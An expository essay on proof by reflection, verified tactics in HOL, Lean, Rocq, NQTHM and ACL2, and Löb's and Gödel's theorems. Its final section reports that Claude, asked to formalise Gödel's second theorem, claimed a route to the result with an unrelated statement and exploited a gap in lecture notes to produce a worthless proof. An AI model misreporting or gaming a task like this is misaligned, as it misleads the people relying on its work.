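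Harrison argued that most procedures spend their time searching, which requires no inference, and that the remaining work is slower only by a constant factor, which rarely makes the difference between feasible and infeasible. For example, comparing two sums like the ones above, each with n terms, takes about n log n steps at best, and HOL could already match that using only primitive rules. As a deliberately hard case, Harrison implemented binary decision diagrams, which represent Boolean formulas and get their speed from sharing parts between them, and the slowdown was about 40 times. Arithmetic was the one clear exception, because a processor adds two integers in a single instruction, while a logic needs many inferences.

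Harrison also thought that real gains would require running real code, which would mean proving things about arrays, pointers and the semantics of an actual programming language. A year later, Harrison (1996) repeated the case in *Metatheory and reflection* but conceded that verified programs could be a systematic way of gaining confidence in theorems that people had proved with a computer's help, such as the four-colour theorem.

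The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its known proofs rely on a computer to check hundreds of configurations, far too many to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof in Coq. The checking program was a function defined in Coq's logic and proved sound, and Coq's kernel evaluated it directly, so the proof did not depend on separate code matching the verified function. This proof is the best counterexample to Harrison's guess that pure mathematics would not need such methods.

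The other famous case, the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, is more mixed. Thomas Hales and colleagues proved it using HOL Light and Isabelle. HOL Light checked the numerical inequalities by primitive inference, which Harrison would have predicted was possible.

The Candle timings show more precisely how far Harrison was right. On the Game of Life, which involves little arithmetic, HOL4 is 66 times slower than Candle for 10 steps and 71 times slower for 1,000, so the slowdown looks like a constant factor. On list reversal, HOL Light's time roughly quadruples whenever the list doubles in length, although the work only doubles. HOL4, whose kernel Bruno Barras had modified to make evaluation fast, doesn't have this problem, so it seems to come from HOL Light's implementation and not from primitive inference as such. Harrison had also blamed much of HOL's slowness on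 poor programming. The gap is far larger in arithmetic, the exception Harrison allowed for. Computing the factorial of 2,048 took HOL4 684 seconds and Candle 11 milliseconds, a factor of about 62,000.

I think Harrison was mostly right about the theory but too little concerned with constant factors. A two-day computation would take more than four months if it ran 70 times slower.

Binary decision diagrams and similar structures are hard to write as functions in the logic, but *Implementing and reasoning about hash-consed data structures in Coq* (2013) describes ways to make this easier. Every node carries a number, and a table ensures that identical nodes get the same number, so comparing two subtrees only requires comparing two numbers. However, the programmer has to prove that every function leaves the tables in a valid state.

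### Checking a conjecture up to 10^14

A positive whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice. For example, 8 and 9 are both powerful. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1976 that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful, and Mollin and Walsh independently made the same conjecture ten years later. It was still open in July 2026. An exhaustive search had reached 10^22, but believing its result means trusting an unpublished program. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) covers a much smaller range in Lean, with the kernel doing all the arithmetic.

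In any three consecutive powerful numbers, the first and third must be odd, because if they were even, one of them would be divisible by 2 but not by 4 and so would not be powerful. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, where a and b are odd and no prime divides b twice, so they can all be listed. Mian and Siddique wrote a function that lists the odd powerful numbers in an interval and picks out the pairs that differ by 2. Then they proved once that if the function's check of an interval returns true, the list the user supplied contains every such pair in that interval.

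After that, each interval needs one short theorem. This is the first of them, with the longer names shortened:

```
theorem chunk_0000 :
    checkChunkT 1 10310522 2500 bTable1e14 [25, 70225] = true := by
  decide +kernel
```

One check confirms that the listing has 2,500 entries between 1 and 10,310,522, and that the only pairs differing by 2 start at 25 and 70,225. The `+kernel` option makes the kernel do the evaluation. Another check confirms that the intervals cover the whole range. The search in each interval extends two numbers past its end so that it doesn't miss a pair that crosses a boundary.

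There are seven pairs below 10^14. In each, some prime divides the middle number exactly once. For 25 and 27, the middle number is 26, which is 2 × 13.

Mian and Siddique needed 320 of these certificates to reach 10^12 and another 3,204 to reach 10^14. Checking all of them takes about 46 hours of processor time, and would have taken much longer if they hadn't investigated why the later intervals were so slow. The first interval took 3.8 seconds and the last took at least 242, although both produced about 2,500 entries. Most of the time went into retesting the same values of b in every interval. They moved the acceptable values into a table, which the kernel checks once, and proved a new soundness theorem for the version that uses it. Rechecking the first 320 intervals then took 2,422 seconds, down from 57,652. This speedup of nearly 24 times came from evaluating a better function, without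 any change to the evaluator.

The finished theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate Python program produced the expected answers in the certificates, so each certificate also confirms that two independent programs agree. The proof still depends only on the kernel's evaluation, and a mistake in the Python program would only have made a certificate fail.

### When evaluation gets stuck

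Sometimes Lean reports that the kernel's evaluation of a test did not reduce to true or false, even though the statement may well be true. This failure is more confusing than a result of false, from which the user at least learns something.

When evaluation gets stuck, the cause is usually how the function recurses. A function like `flatten` calls itself only on parts of its input, so it obviously stops. A square root function that uses binary search also stops, but showing this needs a proof. Proof assistants allow such functions through well-founded recursion. *Redex -> Coq* (2024) explains that in Coq, the function formally recurses on the evidence that the input can't keep shrinking forever. To run the function, the kernel has to evaluate that evidence, and it gets stuck if it reaches an axiom or a lemma that it won't unfold.

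Mian and Siddique therefore couldn't use Lean's library function for square roots. They wrote their own with "fuel", an extra number that goes down by one at every call. A function in that style looks like this:

```
def sqrtAux : Nat → Nat → Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     lo, _,  _ => lo
  | k + 1, lo, hi, n =>
      let mid := (lo + hi) / 2
      if mid * mid ≤ n then sqrtAux k mid hi n
      else sqrtAux k lo mid n
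```

The function now recurses on the fuel, so the kernel can evaluate it without using a termination argument. Each call halves the gap between `lo` and `hi`. In the initial call `sqrtAux 64 0 (n + 1) n`, a fuel of 64 is enough for any n below 2^64. With too little fuel the function would return a wrong answer, so the correctness theorem has to include the bound on n.

Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil (2026), in *PastaLean*, had the same problem and solved it differently. PastaLean translates Python programs into Lean so that things can be proved about them. It also checks the Python program's types and writes a certificate that records, for each variable, what its uses require and what the checker concluded. A 280-line validator rechecks the conclusions without running the 6,400-line engine that produced them. A single proof shows that any conclusion the validator accepts follows from the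 recorded requirements.

Gupta and colleagues wanted PastaLean to output certificates as Lean files that the kernel could check by itself. But the functions that compare types used well-founded recursion, so `decide` and `rfl` got stuck. Lean proves equations for such functions, each giving the function's result on a certain form of input. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote a tactic that simplifies the check with those equations until only `true` is left. This works, but it brings back the proof steps that reflection was supposed to remove. The extra steps were manageable in their tests because no certificate covered more than 181 items, though the largest still exceeded Lean's default limit on recursion depth.

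Gupta and colleagues also hit a case with no such repair. To confirm that a certificate belongs to a particular program, the validator compares hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints. The kernel can't evaluate these string hashes, because Lean computes them with external code, and it can't evaluate the validator's hash-table lookups either. So the researchers split the validator's work in two. The kernel checks that the conclusions follow from the recorded requirements, and the compiled validator checks that the certificate matches the program. The theorem in the Lean file covers only the kernel's check, and they state this in the file's header. They could have proved both parts with `native_decide`, but they didn't want its axiom in every file.

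A computation can run out of memory even when the function is correct. Mian and Siddique checked everything up to 10^8 in a single run in 12.6 seconds, but when they tried 10^9, the kernel's intermediate terms grew past 1.7 GB and the check never finished. They therefore used thousands of separate certificates, each checked in its own process, which releases its memory when it ends.

They also logged everything that went wrong. Once, the check of the big table exceeded Lean's default time limit and aborted, but the script running the job filtered out the error message and reported success.

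## Proving a proof-building program correct once

The function `evenb` answers yes or no, and its soundness theorem covers only that answer. Most tactics, by contrast, take a goal and return a different one, which is still unproved but should be easier. If the tactic also has to give the kernel a proof that the change was valid, every use takes time and memory. Proving one theorem about the tactic instead removes the need to justify each change separately.

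Suppose that a program f takes a formula tree t and either fails or returns a tree t'. The theorem can take two forms:

```
Equivalence:  if f(t) = t', then holds(e, t) if and only if holds(e, t')
Implication:  if f(t) = t', then holds(e, t') implies holds(e, t)
```

Both are quantified over all trees t and t' and all assignments e. The implication is enough for a program that works on whole goals, since a proof of t' then gives a proof of t. It allows f to replace "A or B" with "A", which may turn a provable goal into an unprovable one but can't make a false goal provable. A program that rewrites parts of formulas needs the equivalence, because a part may be under a "not", which reverses the direction of the implication.

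### Boyer and Moore's metafunctions

NQTHM's users have been able to prove and use theorems like this since about 1979. *Metafunctions* (Boyer and Moore, 1979) begins with a user whose prover gets stuck on an easy step. The user can change the prover's code, which risks making it unsound, or guide the proof by hand, which is tedious and only helps once. Adding lemmas is safe, but the prover may not use them as intended.

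Their example is cancelling common terms in an equation. NQTHM could use the law that x + y = x + z is equivalent to y = z, but only if x came first on both sides, so it got nowhere with this:

`(a + i) + (b + k) = j + (k + (i + x))`

No useful lemma could describe cancellation at every possible depth. Boyer and Moore instead wrote a function called `CANCEL`, about 100 lines long with its helper functions. It lists the terms on each side, deletes the ones they share and rebuilds the equation, which here becomes a + b = j + x. Such a function is called a metafunction. The user defines it in NQTHM's own logic and asks the prover to prove this:

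```
(IMPLIES (FORMP X)
         (AND (EQUAL (MEANING X A)
                     (MEANING (CANCEL X) A))
              (FORMP (CANCEL X))))
```

`FORMP` recognises well-formed trees, and `MEANING` is the denotation function. The theorem is the equivalence form plus a guarantee that the output is well formed.

The theorem justifies using `CANCEL` in proofs. Suppose the prover is working on a formula p, represented by the tree c. Running `CANCEL` on c gives a tree d, which represents some formula q. By the theorem, c and d have the same meaning under every assignment, including the one that maps each variable's name to the variable itself. Under that assignment, c means p and d means q, so p = q.

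The prover skips these steps and replaces p with q, because Boyer and Moore proved on paper that the steps always work. Quoting the formula also takes no extra computation, because NQTHM's internal data structure for a formula is, apart from a wrapper, the same object as the quoted tree. The compiled `CANCEL` can therefore run directly on the prover's working data. Boyer, Kaufmann and Moore report in *Metafunctions in Nqthm and Acl2* that Boyer and Moore had rewritten NQTHM to make this possible.

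A theorem about `MEANING` could become outdated as users add definitions. Boyer and Moore avoided this by giving `MEANING` axioms only for the functions that exist when the user proves the theorem. The axioms leave its value unspecified on trees that mention other functions. A later version of `MEANING` that also interprets the new functions satisfies the same axioms, so the old proof still works.

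The first attempt to prove `CANCEL` correct exposed a bug. The function cancelled every copy of a term on one side against a single copy on the other, which turned a + (a + (b + c)) = a + (x + y) into b + c = x + y. `CANCEL` also has to handle terms that aren't numbers, because NQTHM's logic has no types and its addition treats anything that isn't a number as zero. Simplifying a = a + b to 0 = b would be wrong, because if a isn't a number, the first equation is false whatever b is. `CANCEL` therefore returns a formula that also tests whether a is a number.

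One author found the lemmas for the proof in less than a day, and the prover needed about eight minutes of processor time. In regular use, `CANCEL` slowed NQTHM down by roughly 0.5% on several hundred theorems, most of which had no arithmetic in them. Boyer and Moore suspected that the same proof would take weeks in a simple proof checker.

### Using facts from the current session

ACL2, the successor to NQTHM, extends metafunctions. Boyer and colleagues describe conditional versions, in which a second function generates a side condition that must hold before the metafunction applies. For `CANCEL`, the condition could be that all the terms in the equation are numbers. Users can also define their own version of `MEANING`, which needs to cover only the functions that matter for the proof.

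In *Meta-extract*, Kaufmann and Swords (2017) use the term "pseudo-evaluator" for a function about which ACL2 has only a few facts, for example that it evaluates a sum by evaluating both parts and adding the results. A real evaluator for all of ACL2 would satisfy the same facts, so anything that follows from them is also true of the real evaluator. Users can't define the real evaluator inside ACL2 without making the logic unsound, since it would have to evaluate terms that mention itself.

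Before ACL2 6.0, released in December 2012, a metafunction could look up a definition or call ACL2's rewriter, but its correctness proof couldn't assume that the definition was true or that the rewriter's answer was right. For example, if a program writes v to field j of a record and then reads field i, the result should be v when i = j and the old content of field i otherwise. A record with 20 fields would need 400 rewrite rules, one for each pair of fields. One metafunction can replace them all by looking up the definitions of the reading and writing functions to see which fields they use, but its correctness proof depends on those definitions being true.

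The feature called meta-extract solves this by allowing extra hypotheses in the correctness theorem. Write `ev` for the pseudo-evaluator:

`if ev(fact, b) is true, then ev(t, a) = ev(f(t), a)`

The fact can be an earlier theorem, a definition, the result of running a function on particular values, or an answer from the prover's own rewriter or arithmetic procedure. The user needs the hypotheses only to prove the theorem, and ACL2 doesn't check them when it applies f.

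The hardware company Centaur Technology used one such program, GL, every day to verify its designs. GL translates statements about circuits into Boolean formulas. Before meta-extract, GL had to return every definition it used as an extra statement to prove, and it could run only functions from a list fixed in advance.

Kaufmann and Swords justify the extra hypotheses by pointing out that ACL2's users already rely on its database and rewriter being sound. That's reasonable, but the detailed argument is an essay in ACL2's source code, not a theorem of ACL2. They don't see how to state as an axiom that the database is correct, and the proposals they had heard were unsound.

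### A tautology checker in Rocq

Gitpedia's *Metarocq* lists a verified tautology checker among MetaRocq's examples. The MPRI PRFA course notes build a small checker from scratch, and its code shows how much of such a tactic can be proved correct.

The notes define formula trees made of variables, true, false, "and", "or" and "implies". A function called `reflect` turns a tree into a Rocq proposition, and `decider` computes true or false from a Boolean value for each variable. The notes prove that `decider` returns true exactly when the whole proposition holds, provided that each Boolean value matches the truth of its variable's proposition. To use this on arbitrary propositions, the notes add an axiom that lets a program branch on whether a given proposition is true.

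Another function, `reify_rec`, reads the goal as a MetaRocq `term` and builds the formula tree. Nobody proved anything about `reify_rec`, so the kernel has to check on every call that the tree unfolds to the goal. This check catches a bug in `reify_rec`, which keeps a numbered list of the variables found so far but discards it at every `True` or `False`. On the goal A → True → B → A, it numbers A as 0, discards the list at `True`, and then numbers B as 0 too. The resulting tree means B → True → B → A. The kernel rejects it because it doesn't match the goal, so the tactic fails on an obvious tautology.

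One of the tests in the notes contains `True` and passes anyway, because its variables happen to come up again in the same order. *Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a chapter on proof by reflection in Rocq, warns that bugs in unverified tactics can stay hidden like this until somebody tries a complicated enough goal.

A theorem could also cover a program that works on MetaRocq terms directly, such as `prove`, the core of the Rocq tactic `close_conj`. This requires a definition of what the terms mean. *The MetaCoq Project* points out that the syntax trees of the original plugin had none. As Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, explains, MetaRocq now has a typing relation, written Σ; Γ ⊢ t : T. It means that t has type T, given the global definitions Σ and the local variables and hypotheses Γ. For a well-formed goal T, the theorem about `prove` would be:

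`if prove Γ T = Some p, then Σ; Γ ⊢ p : T`

This would guarantee that p passes an exact type check, but it wouldn't let anyone skip the check. It would only show that T has a well-typed proof, which is □T, and getting from □T to T requires a reflection principle. The theorem about `decider` avoids the problem because `reflect` produces the actual proposition, but `reflect` only covers a small language.

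The theorem about `prove` would also leave out the commands that surround it in the tactic, since OCaml code interprets the Template monad.

### Rtac: soundness proofs built from parts

Malecha and Bengtson (2014), in *Rtac*, complained that reflective procedures took much longer to write than the equivalent tactics. Their solution, Rtac, is a small tactic language inside Rocq whose building blocks already have soundness proofs. The conjunction tactic could look like this:

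```
Definition close_conj : rtac :=
  REC 100 (fun rec =>
    FIRST [ EASSUMPTION
          | EAPPLY lem_conj ;; ON_ALL rec ]) IDTAC.
```

`EASSUMPTION` looks for a matching hypothesis, `lem_conj` is a quoted version of Rocq's `conj`, and 100 limits the depth of the recursion.

Rtac quotes the goal, its hypotheses and any holes as trees in a language called MirrorCore, which has variables, functions, function application, and any basic types and symbols the user adds. MirrorCore's denotation function turns a well-typed tree into a Rocq value and returns `None` for an ill-typed one.

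A tactic takes a context and a goal, and either fails or returns a new context and the remaining goals. Malecha and Bengtson, in *Extensible and Efficient Automation through Reflective Tactics*, call a tactic sound if, whenever it succeeds, the remaining goals imply the original one in the new context. The new context must also preserve everything already proved in the old one, because tactics fill holes that several goals may share.

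The soundness proof for `close_conj` follows the structure of its code. `FIRST` is sound if all its alternatives are, and `EAPPLY` is sound if the quoted lemma denotes a true statement. `REC` is sound if its fallback tactic is sound and its body turns sound tactics into sound tactics. Rocq can assemble the proof automatically from these facts.

Malecha and Bengtson tested Rtac on a verifier for a toy programming language. On a program that adds one to each of 26 variables, the original Ltac version took 151 seconds and the Rtac version took less than 2. Converting the verifier took a little over a day. Counting a day as eight hours, about 200 runs of that size would save as much time as the conversion took.

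In tests on equations between sums, Rtac was faster than Ltac only once there were about 8 terms. The kernel's final check was faster with Rtac only on much larger problems, because Rocq reruns the entire Rtac search during this check, whereas an Ltac proof contains only the steps that worked.

The conversion had other drawbacks. Rocq's powerful arithmetic tactics, `omega` and `psatz`, don't work inside Rtac, so Malecha and Bengtson had to write their own arithmetic steps. They also had to write code to unfold definitions, because MirrorCore treats symbols as opaque. MirrorCore doesn't directly support dependent types or polymorphism. Users can write new building blocks, but Malecha and Bengtson warn that this is still quite difficult.

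### What is missing in Lean

Ziliani, Dreyer and Krishnaswami object in *Mtac* that some tactic languages offer no way to specify a tactic's behaviour in the prover's own logic. This is true of Lean's tactic monads, which have no semantics that a proof could use. To prove that the Lean function `closeConj` only ever fills a goal with a valid proof, someone would need to know, for instance, that reading a hole after filling it returns the term that was put there. But `MetaM` keeps its state in mutable references, which external code reads and writes. The logic has types for these operations but no equations for what they do. Lean also declares `whnf` as an opaque constant, so a proof can't unfold it, and `isDefEq` depends on another such constant. Even if these obstacles were removed, the theorem would still need a typing relation for `Expr` (see "Verifying the proof checkers of Rocq and Lean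 inside themselves").

Lean users can avoid the monads by putting the important work in an ordinary function. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which handles fixed-width binary arithmetic, sends the search to an external solver. It then checks the solver's certificate with a program that its developers proved correct in Lean.

### When checking each output is better

For most tactics, checking each output is better than proving the tactic correct. Harrison argues that designing a procedure to produce primitive steps is normally easier than proving its code correct. Authors also change their tactics often, and every change to a verified tactic may require a new proof. Verifying a tactic is hard to justify unless it runs many times or produces very large proofs.

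Some tactics combine the two approaches. Rocq's `rtauto` uses unverified code to search for a proof of a tautology, then uses reflection to build the proof term. This suits problems where the search is complicated but its result is easy to check.

Checking each output also protects against mistakes in the verification. ACL2 puts a metafunction's output into the proof without checking it, so an error in the compiler or in the argument for meta-extract could lead to a false theorem. Rtac is less exposed to such errors because the kernel checks the soundness theorem and reruns the tactic.

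How much upkeep a proof needs depends on what its theorem is about. The theorem about `decider` concerns a private language of formulas, so changes to Rocq's syntax hardly affect it. The unverified `reify_rec` is more fragile because it recognises "and" by its full path in the library. If the library's maintainers moved "and", `reify_rec` would treat every conjunction as an unknown variable, and the tactic would prove less but remain sound. Theorems about MetaRocq terms depend on typing rules that must be updated as Rocq changes. In 2021, Sozeau noted that these rules didn't yet cover two recent additions, a new kind of proposition and built-in machine numbers.

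When a reasoner studies its own search procedure, a thousand proofs accepted by the kernel show only that those thousand theorems are true. They don't show whether the next search will finish or which provable goals the procedure will miss. A soundness theorem covers future outputs, but even a procedure that always fails is sound. To choose between procedures, the reasoner also needs theorems about termination and about which goals each procedure can solve.

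NQTHM proved all of this for one small case, a decision procedure for propositional logic. The procedure always stops, accepts only tautologies and accepts every tautology. Boyer and Moore call it a much more difficult metafunction than `CANCEL`.

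## What a consistent reasoner cannot prove about itself

NQTHM could prove so much about its propositional procedure because NQTHM's own logic is far stronger than propositional logic. A reasoner trying to show that everything it proves is true lacks this advantage, because it is studying the same logic it uses. It would have to prove the reflection principle □φ → φ for every statement φ. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic can do this.

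### Löb's theorem

Logicians assign a number to every formula and every proof, so "x is a proof of φ" becomes a statement about numbers. □φ states that such an x exists. Löb's theorem depends on three facts about □, where ⊢ φ means that the system proves φ:

```
D1   if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ
D2   ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
D3   ⊢ □φ → □□φ
```

D1 holds because a system that has a proof of φ can check that proof and so prove that it exists. D2 is modus ponens and D3 is D1, both stated inside the system. D1 is a rule that applies only when the system has proved φ without any assumptions. It differs from the formula φ → □φ, which would mean that everything true is provable.

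The proof also needs a sentence about its own provability. For every φ there is a sentence ψ with

`⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)`

so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, use the example "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Self-reference like this looks like cheating, but it works the same way as a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Start with a template: "If filling the blank in ___ with its own quotation gives a provable sentence, then φ." Now fill the blank with a quotation of the template. The result is a sentence about a certain sentence, and when we work out which one, it turns out to be the sentence we just wrote.

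Suppose that the system proves □φ → φ for some particular φ. Then it also proves every other line here:

```
 1.  □φ → φ                     assumption
 2.  ψ → (□ψ → φ)               choice of ψ
 3.  □(ψ → (□ψ → φ))            D1 on line 2
 4.  □ψ → □(□ψ → φ)             D2 and line 3
 5.  □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ)     D2
 6.  □ψ → □□ψ                   D3
 7.  □ψ → □φ                    lines 4, 5, 6
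 8.  □ψ → φ                     lines 7, 1
 9.  ψ                          line 8, choice of ψ
10.  □ψ                         D1 on line 9
11.  φ                          lines 8, 10
```

Lines 2 to 7 show, without using the assumption, that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. Line 8 uses the assumption to go from "φ is provable" to φ. But line 8 is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ, and φ follows. This is Löb's theorem: a system can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, so the principle gives it no new theorems.

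### Gödel's second theorem and the overconfident reasoner

Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the usual formula for consistency, which means "there is no proof of a contradiction". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this formula also proves ⊥. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

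Carrying out this argument inside the system gives the formalised Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) explains that setting φ to ⊥ gives a formalised second incompleteness theorem. The system therefore proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Suppose a reasoner adds a harmless-looking axiom for every φ: "if I can prove φ, then φ". Each axiom supplies line 1 of the derivation, and the other ten lines then prove φ. The reasoner can therefore prove that a proposed successor is safe without examining its design, but it can also prove that the successor is unsafe and that 0 = 1.

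The trouble arises because "I" in the new axiom refers to the reasoner with that axiom included. An axiom about only what the reasoner could prove beforehand avoids this trouble, but adding it creates a different, stronger reasoner with the same limits on what it can prove about itself (see "Getting from provable to true by assuming more").

A reasoner can still follow the principle in practice. If it proves □φ, it can search for a proof of φ, and if it is sound, the search will succeed. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) uses the name Kreisel's condition for the requirement that if ⊢ □φ, then ⊢ φ. The condition holds for any system that proves a search will succeed only when it really will. Consistency alone isn't enough. For example, a new system can be made by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA), the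 standard axioms for the natural numbers. If PA is consistent, so is the new system, because PA can't refute the axiom. But the new system proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and a search for that proof would never end.

### A total language has no interpreter for itself

When propositions are types, □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X. A proof of □X → X is then a function that takes a program's syntax tree and returns the program's value. Gross and colleagues point out that □X → X is the type of an interpreter.

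Rocq, Lean and Agda require the programs they accept as proofs to terminate, since a program that loops forever could have any type, including that of a false proposition. Suppose that Löb's theorem holds for a total language, meaning one in which every program terminates, and that the language has an interpreter written in itself. The interpreter has to work at every type, including the empty type ⊥. By Löb's theorem, there is then a program of type ⊥, which is a proof of a contradiction.

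Gross and colleagues sketch why Python can run Python without breaking, using a program that tries to build the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". To find out what the sentence is, the program has to evaluate its own source, which requires the same evaluation again. This never finishes, so the program never proves that Santa Claus exists.

MetaRocq's unquoting command isn't an exception either, because it runs as OCaml code outside the logic and doesn't use a Rocq function of type □X → X.

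### Twelve lines of Agda

Gross and colleagues have a version of Löb's theorem that takes only twelve lines of Agda. Here it is with plainer names:

```
data Type : Set where
  _⇒_ : Type → Type → Type
  Box : Type → Type
data □ : Type → Set where
  Löb : ∀ {X} → □ (Box X ⇒ X) → □ X
meaning : Type → Set
meaning (A ⇒ B) = meaning A → meaning B
meaning (Box X) = □ X
run : ∀ {X} → □ X → meaning X
run (Löb f) = run f (Löb f)
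löb : ∀ {X} → □ (Box X ⇒ X) → meaning X
löb f = run (Löb f)
```

The first three lines define the types of a tiny inner language. It has function types, and for every type X a type `Box X` of syntax trees for programs of type X. The next two lines define the programs. Their only constructor is `Löb`, which takes an interpreter for X and returns a program of type X, so the inner language has Löb's theorem as a primitive rule.

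`meaning` is the denotation function for types, and `run` is the denotation function for programs. `run` has a single clause, which handles `Löb f`. It first runs `f`, which yields a function that turns syntax trees of type X into values. It then applies that function to `Löb f`, which is itself a syntax tree of type X. Agda accepts the recursion because `f` is a smaller tree than `Löb f`.

Löb's theorem was added to the inner language as a rule, not proved, and the language has no programs, because making one with `Löb` requires another program to start from. The result is still informative because the clause for `Löb` doesn't depend on which other constructors exist. It still works if someone adds pairs, numbers or anything else whose meaning can be explained in the same self-contained way. So adding Löb's theorem to such a language can't create a contradiction, and no collection of such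 features can refute it.

Gross and colleagues then add a type `Top` with one program and an empty type `Bot`. The impossibility of interpreters takes two more lines:

```
no-interpreters : ¬ (∀ {X} → □ (Box X ⇒ X))
no-interpreters interp = löb (interp {Bot})
```

`run` is an interpreter for the inner language, written in Agda, the outer logic. It proves in Agda that the inner language has no program of type `Bot`, but nobody can translate that proof into the inner language.

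The twelve lines don't show that Löb's theorem holds for every total language. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg built a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed language in which every program terminates. Their interpreter doesn't contradict the result, because Gross and colleagues assume that the language has its own syntax trees for types. Brown and Palsberg's representation has none and instead labels each program tree with an actual type of the surrounding language. In that setting, the `Löb` constructor can be written in two ways. One takes an argument of type □(□X → X), which breaks a rule that keeps Agda's datatypes consistent. The other takes □(X → X), and running it would require a function that turns any function from X to X into an X. Applying that function to the identity function on `Bot` would give a contradiction. Löb's theorem therefore isn't valid there and doesn't rule out the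 interpreter.

Two longer developments prove Löb's theorem instead of adding it as a rule. One takes about a hundred lines and assumes that the language has quines for types. The other builds the quine and assumes only a function that adds a level of quotation, turning a program's tree into a tree that represents that tree. The quine was awkward to type because its template is a type with a hole, the hole takes a type with a hole, and so on, which seems to make the template's type infinitely long. Gross and colleagues dealt with this by hiding the type of the hole inside a pair.

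The remaining task was to do this for a full type theory and define the syntax trees and quotation function within it. MetaRocq's `quotation` package is meant to do part of this for Rocq. The goal is a function from □T to □□T, as D3 requires. While the project was still called MetaCoq, its documentation listed such a function as finished for bare syntax trees. It listed the version that matters for Löb's theorem, in which each tree comes with a proof that it has type T, as still in progress.

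### Building □ out of arithmetic

Agda's datatypes make syntax trees easy to define, but arithmetic has only numbers. Proving Löb's theorem for Peano arithmetic (PA) therefore requires defining the provability predicate □ using addition and multiplication, then proving the derivability conditions D1 to D3 inside the system. Most textbooks cover this part only briefly.

Paulson completed a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in Isabelle in 2015. To make the coding easier, he replaced numbers with hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose elements are finite sets, and so on. Russell O'Connor's earlier development in Coq had taken several of the necessary facts as axioms.

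In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) hoped to avoid most of the coding. Others had done this for Gödel's first theorem by assuming a form of Church's thesis, the axiom that each function from numbers to numbers has an arithmetical formula that represents it. The axiom supplies self-referential sentences, and a formula that PA proves of exactly the provable statements, without anyone having to write down the representing formulas.

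The axiom isn't enough for Löb's theorem. For the function that adds one, it supplies a formula S(x, y) such that PA proves S(0, 1), S(1, 2), S(2, 3) and so on, each by a separate proof. It doesn't give a PA proof that S(x, x + 1) holds for every x, because it concerns only particular numbers. D2 and D3 are general statements about unknown proofs, so they need the general version. Bailitis and colleagues cite earlier work that found a formula that correctly picks out the provable statements but for which Gödel's second theorem fails.

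Their Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore assumes D1 to D3 as well as the axiom. They also extended PA with built-in functions on lists, defined □ in that extension, and proved D1 and D2, but had not yet proved D3. The proof of D2 took about 400 lines. In Isabelle, where Paulson had already done the hard part, they added Löb's theorem in about 100 lines without any axioms.

*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) proves the theorem for a small, quantifier-free system of arithmetic due to Alonzo Church. Coquand had Anthropic's AI model Claude write the whole proof, which is about 50,000 lines of Agda with no unproved assumptions.

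Two earlier attempts failed. Coquand first let Claude work alone from a paper containing a theorem that neither of them knew was false. After several days, Claude couldn't prove the theorem but reported another route to Gödel's result, though the statement it had proved had almost nothing to do with Gödel's.

Coquand then switched to James Guard's 1963 lecture notes. The notes describe a function `thmT` that lists the codes of all theorems, but they don't require that everything on the list be a theorem. Claude used this gap to produce a very short and worthless proof. If the list can wrongly include 0 = 1, the system may be able to prove that 0 = 1 is on it. A proof of "0 = 1 is not on the list" would then give a contradiction, and so 0 = 1, without any of Gödel's reasoning. In the final version, `thmT` returns the theorem 0 = 0 for any number that doesn't code a proof.

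The finished theorem has the type

`godelII : Deriv ConSchema → Deriv P_false`

so it is a function that turns any derivation of consistency into a derivation of 0 = 1. To judge whether this is Gödel's theorem, a reader has to check that line, the system's seventeen axioms and rules, and the definition of `thmT`. The rest is Agda's job.

Here too, a fact about particular numbers had to be proved for a variable. A numeral such as 3 contains no variables, so substituting into it changes nothing. The proof needs this fact as a theorem of the inner system, stated for an unknown number x and proved by induction within that system. Guard's notes don't mention this theorem, and Coquand had to tell Claude to prove it.

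Nine days later, Coquand (2026) followed up with *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, which proves the second theorem by a different route, found by Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz. Here a number counts as simple if some program below a fixed length outputs it. Gregory Chaitin showed that, for a suitable length, a consistent system can't prove that any particular number isn't simple. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and output the number, which would make the number simple.

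Take the numbers from 0 to N, where N is the number of short programs. There are N + 1 of them, so they can't all be simple. Suppose the system also proves its own consistency. If 1 to N were all simple, the system could verify this by running the programs, deduce that 0 isn't simple, and contradict Chaitin's theorem. So 1 to N aren't all simple. By the same argument, 2 to N aren't all simple, and so on until no numbers are left and the system has proved 0 = 1. Coquand compares this to the old paradox of removing grains from a heap of sand. Claude wrote this proof as well. It got stuck mainly on bounding the programs' running time, until Coquand suggested a known method.

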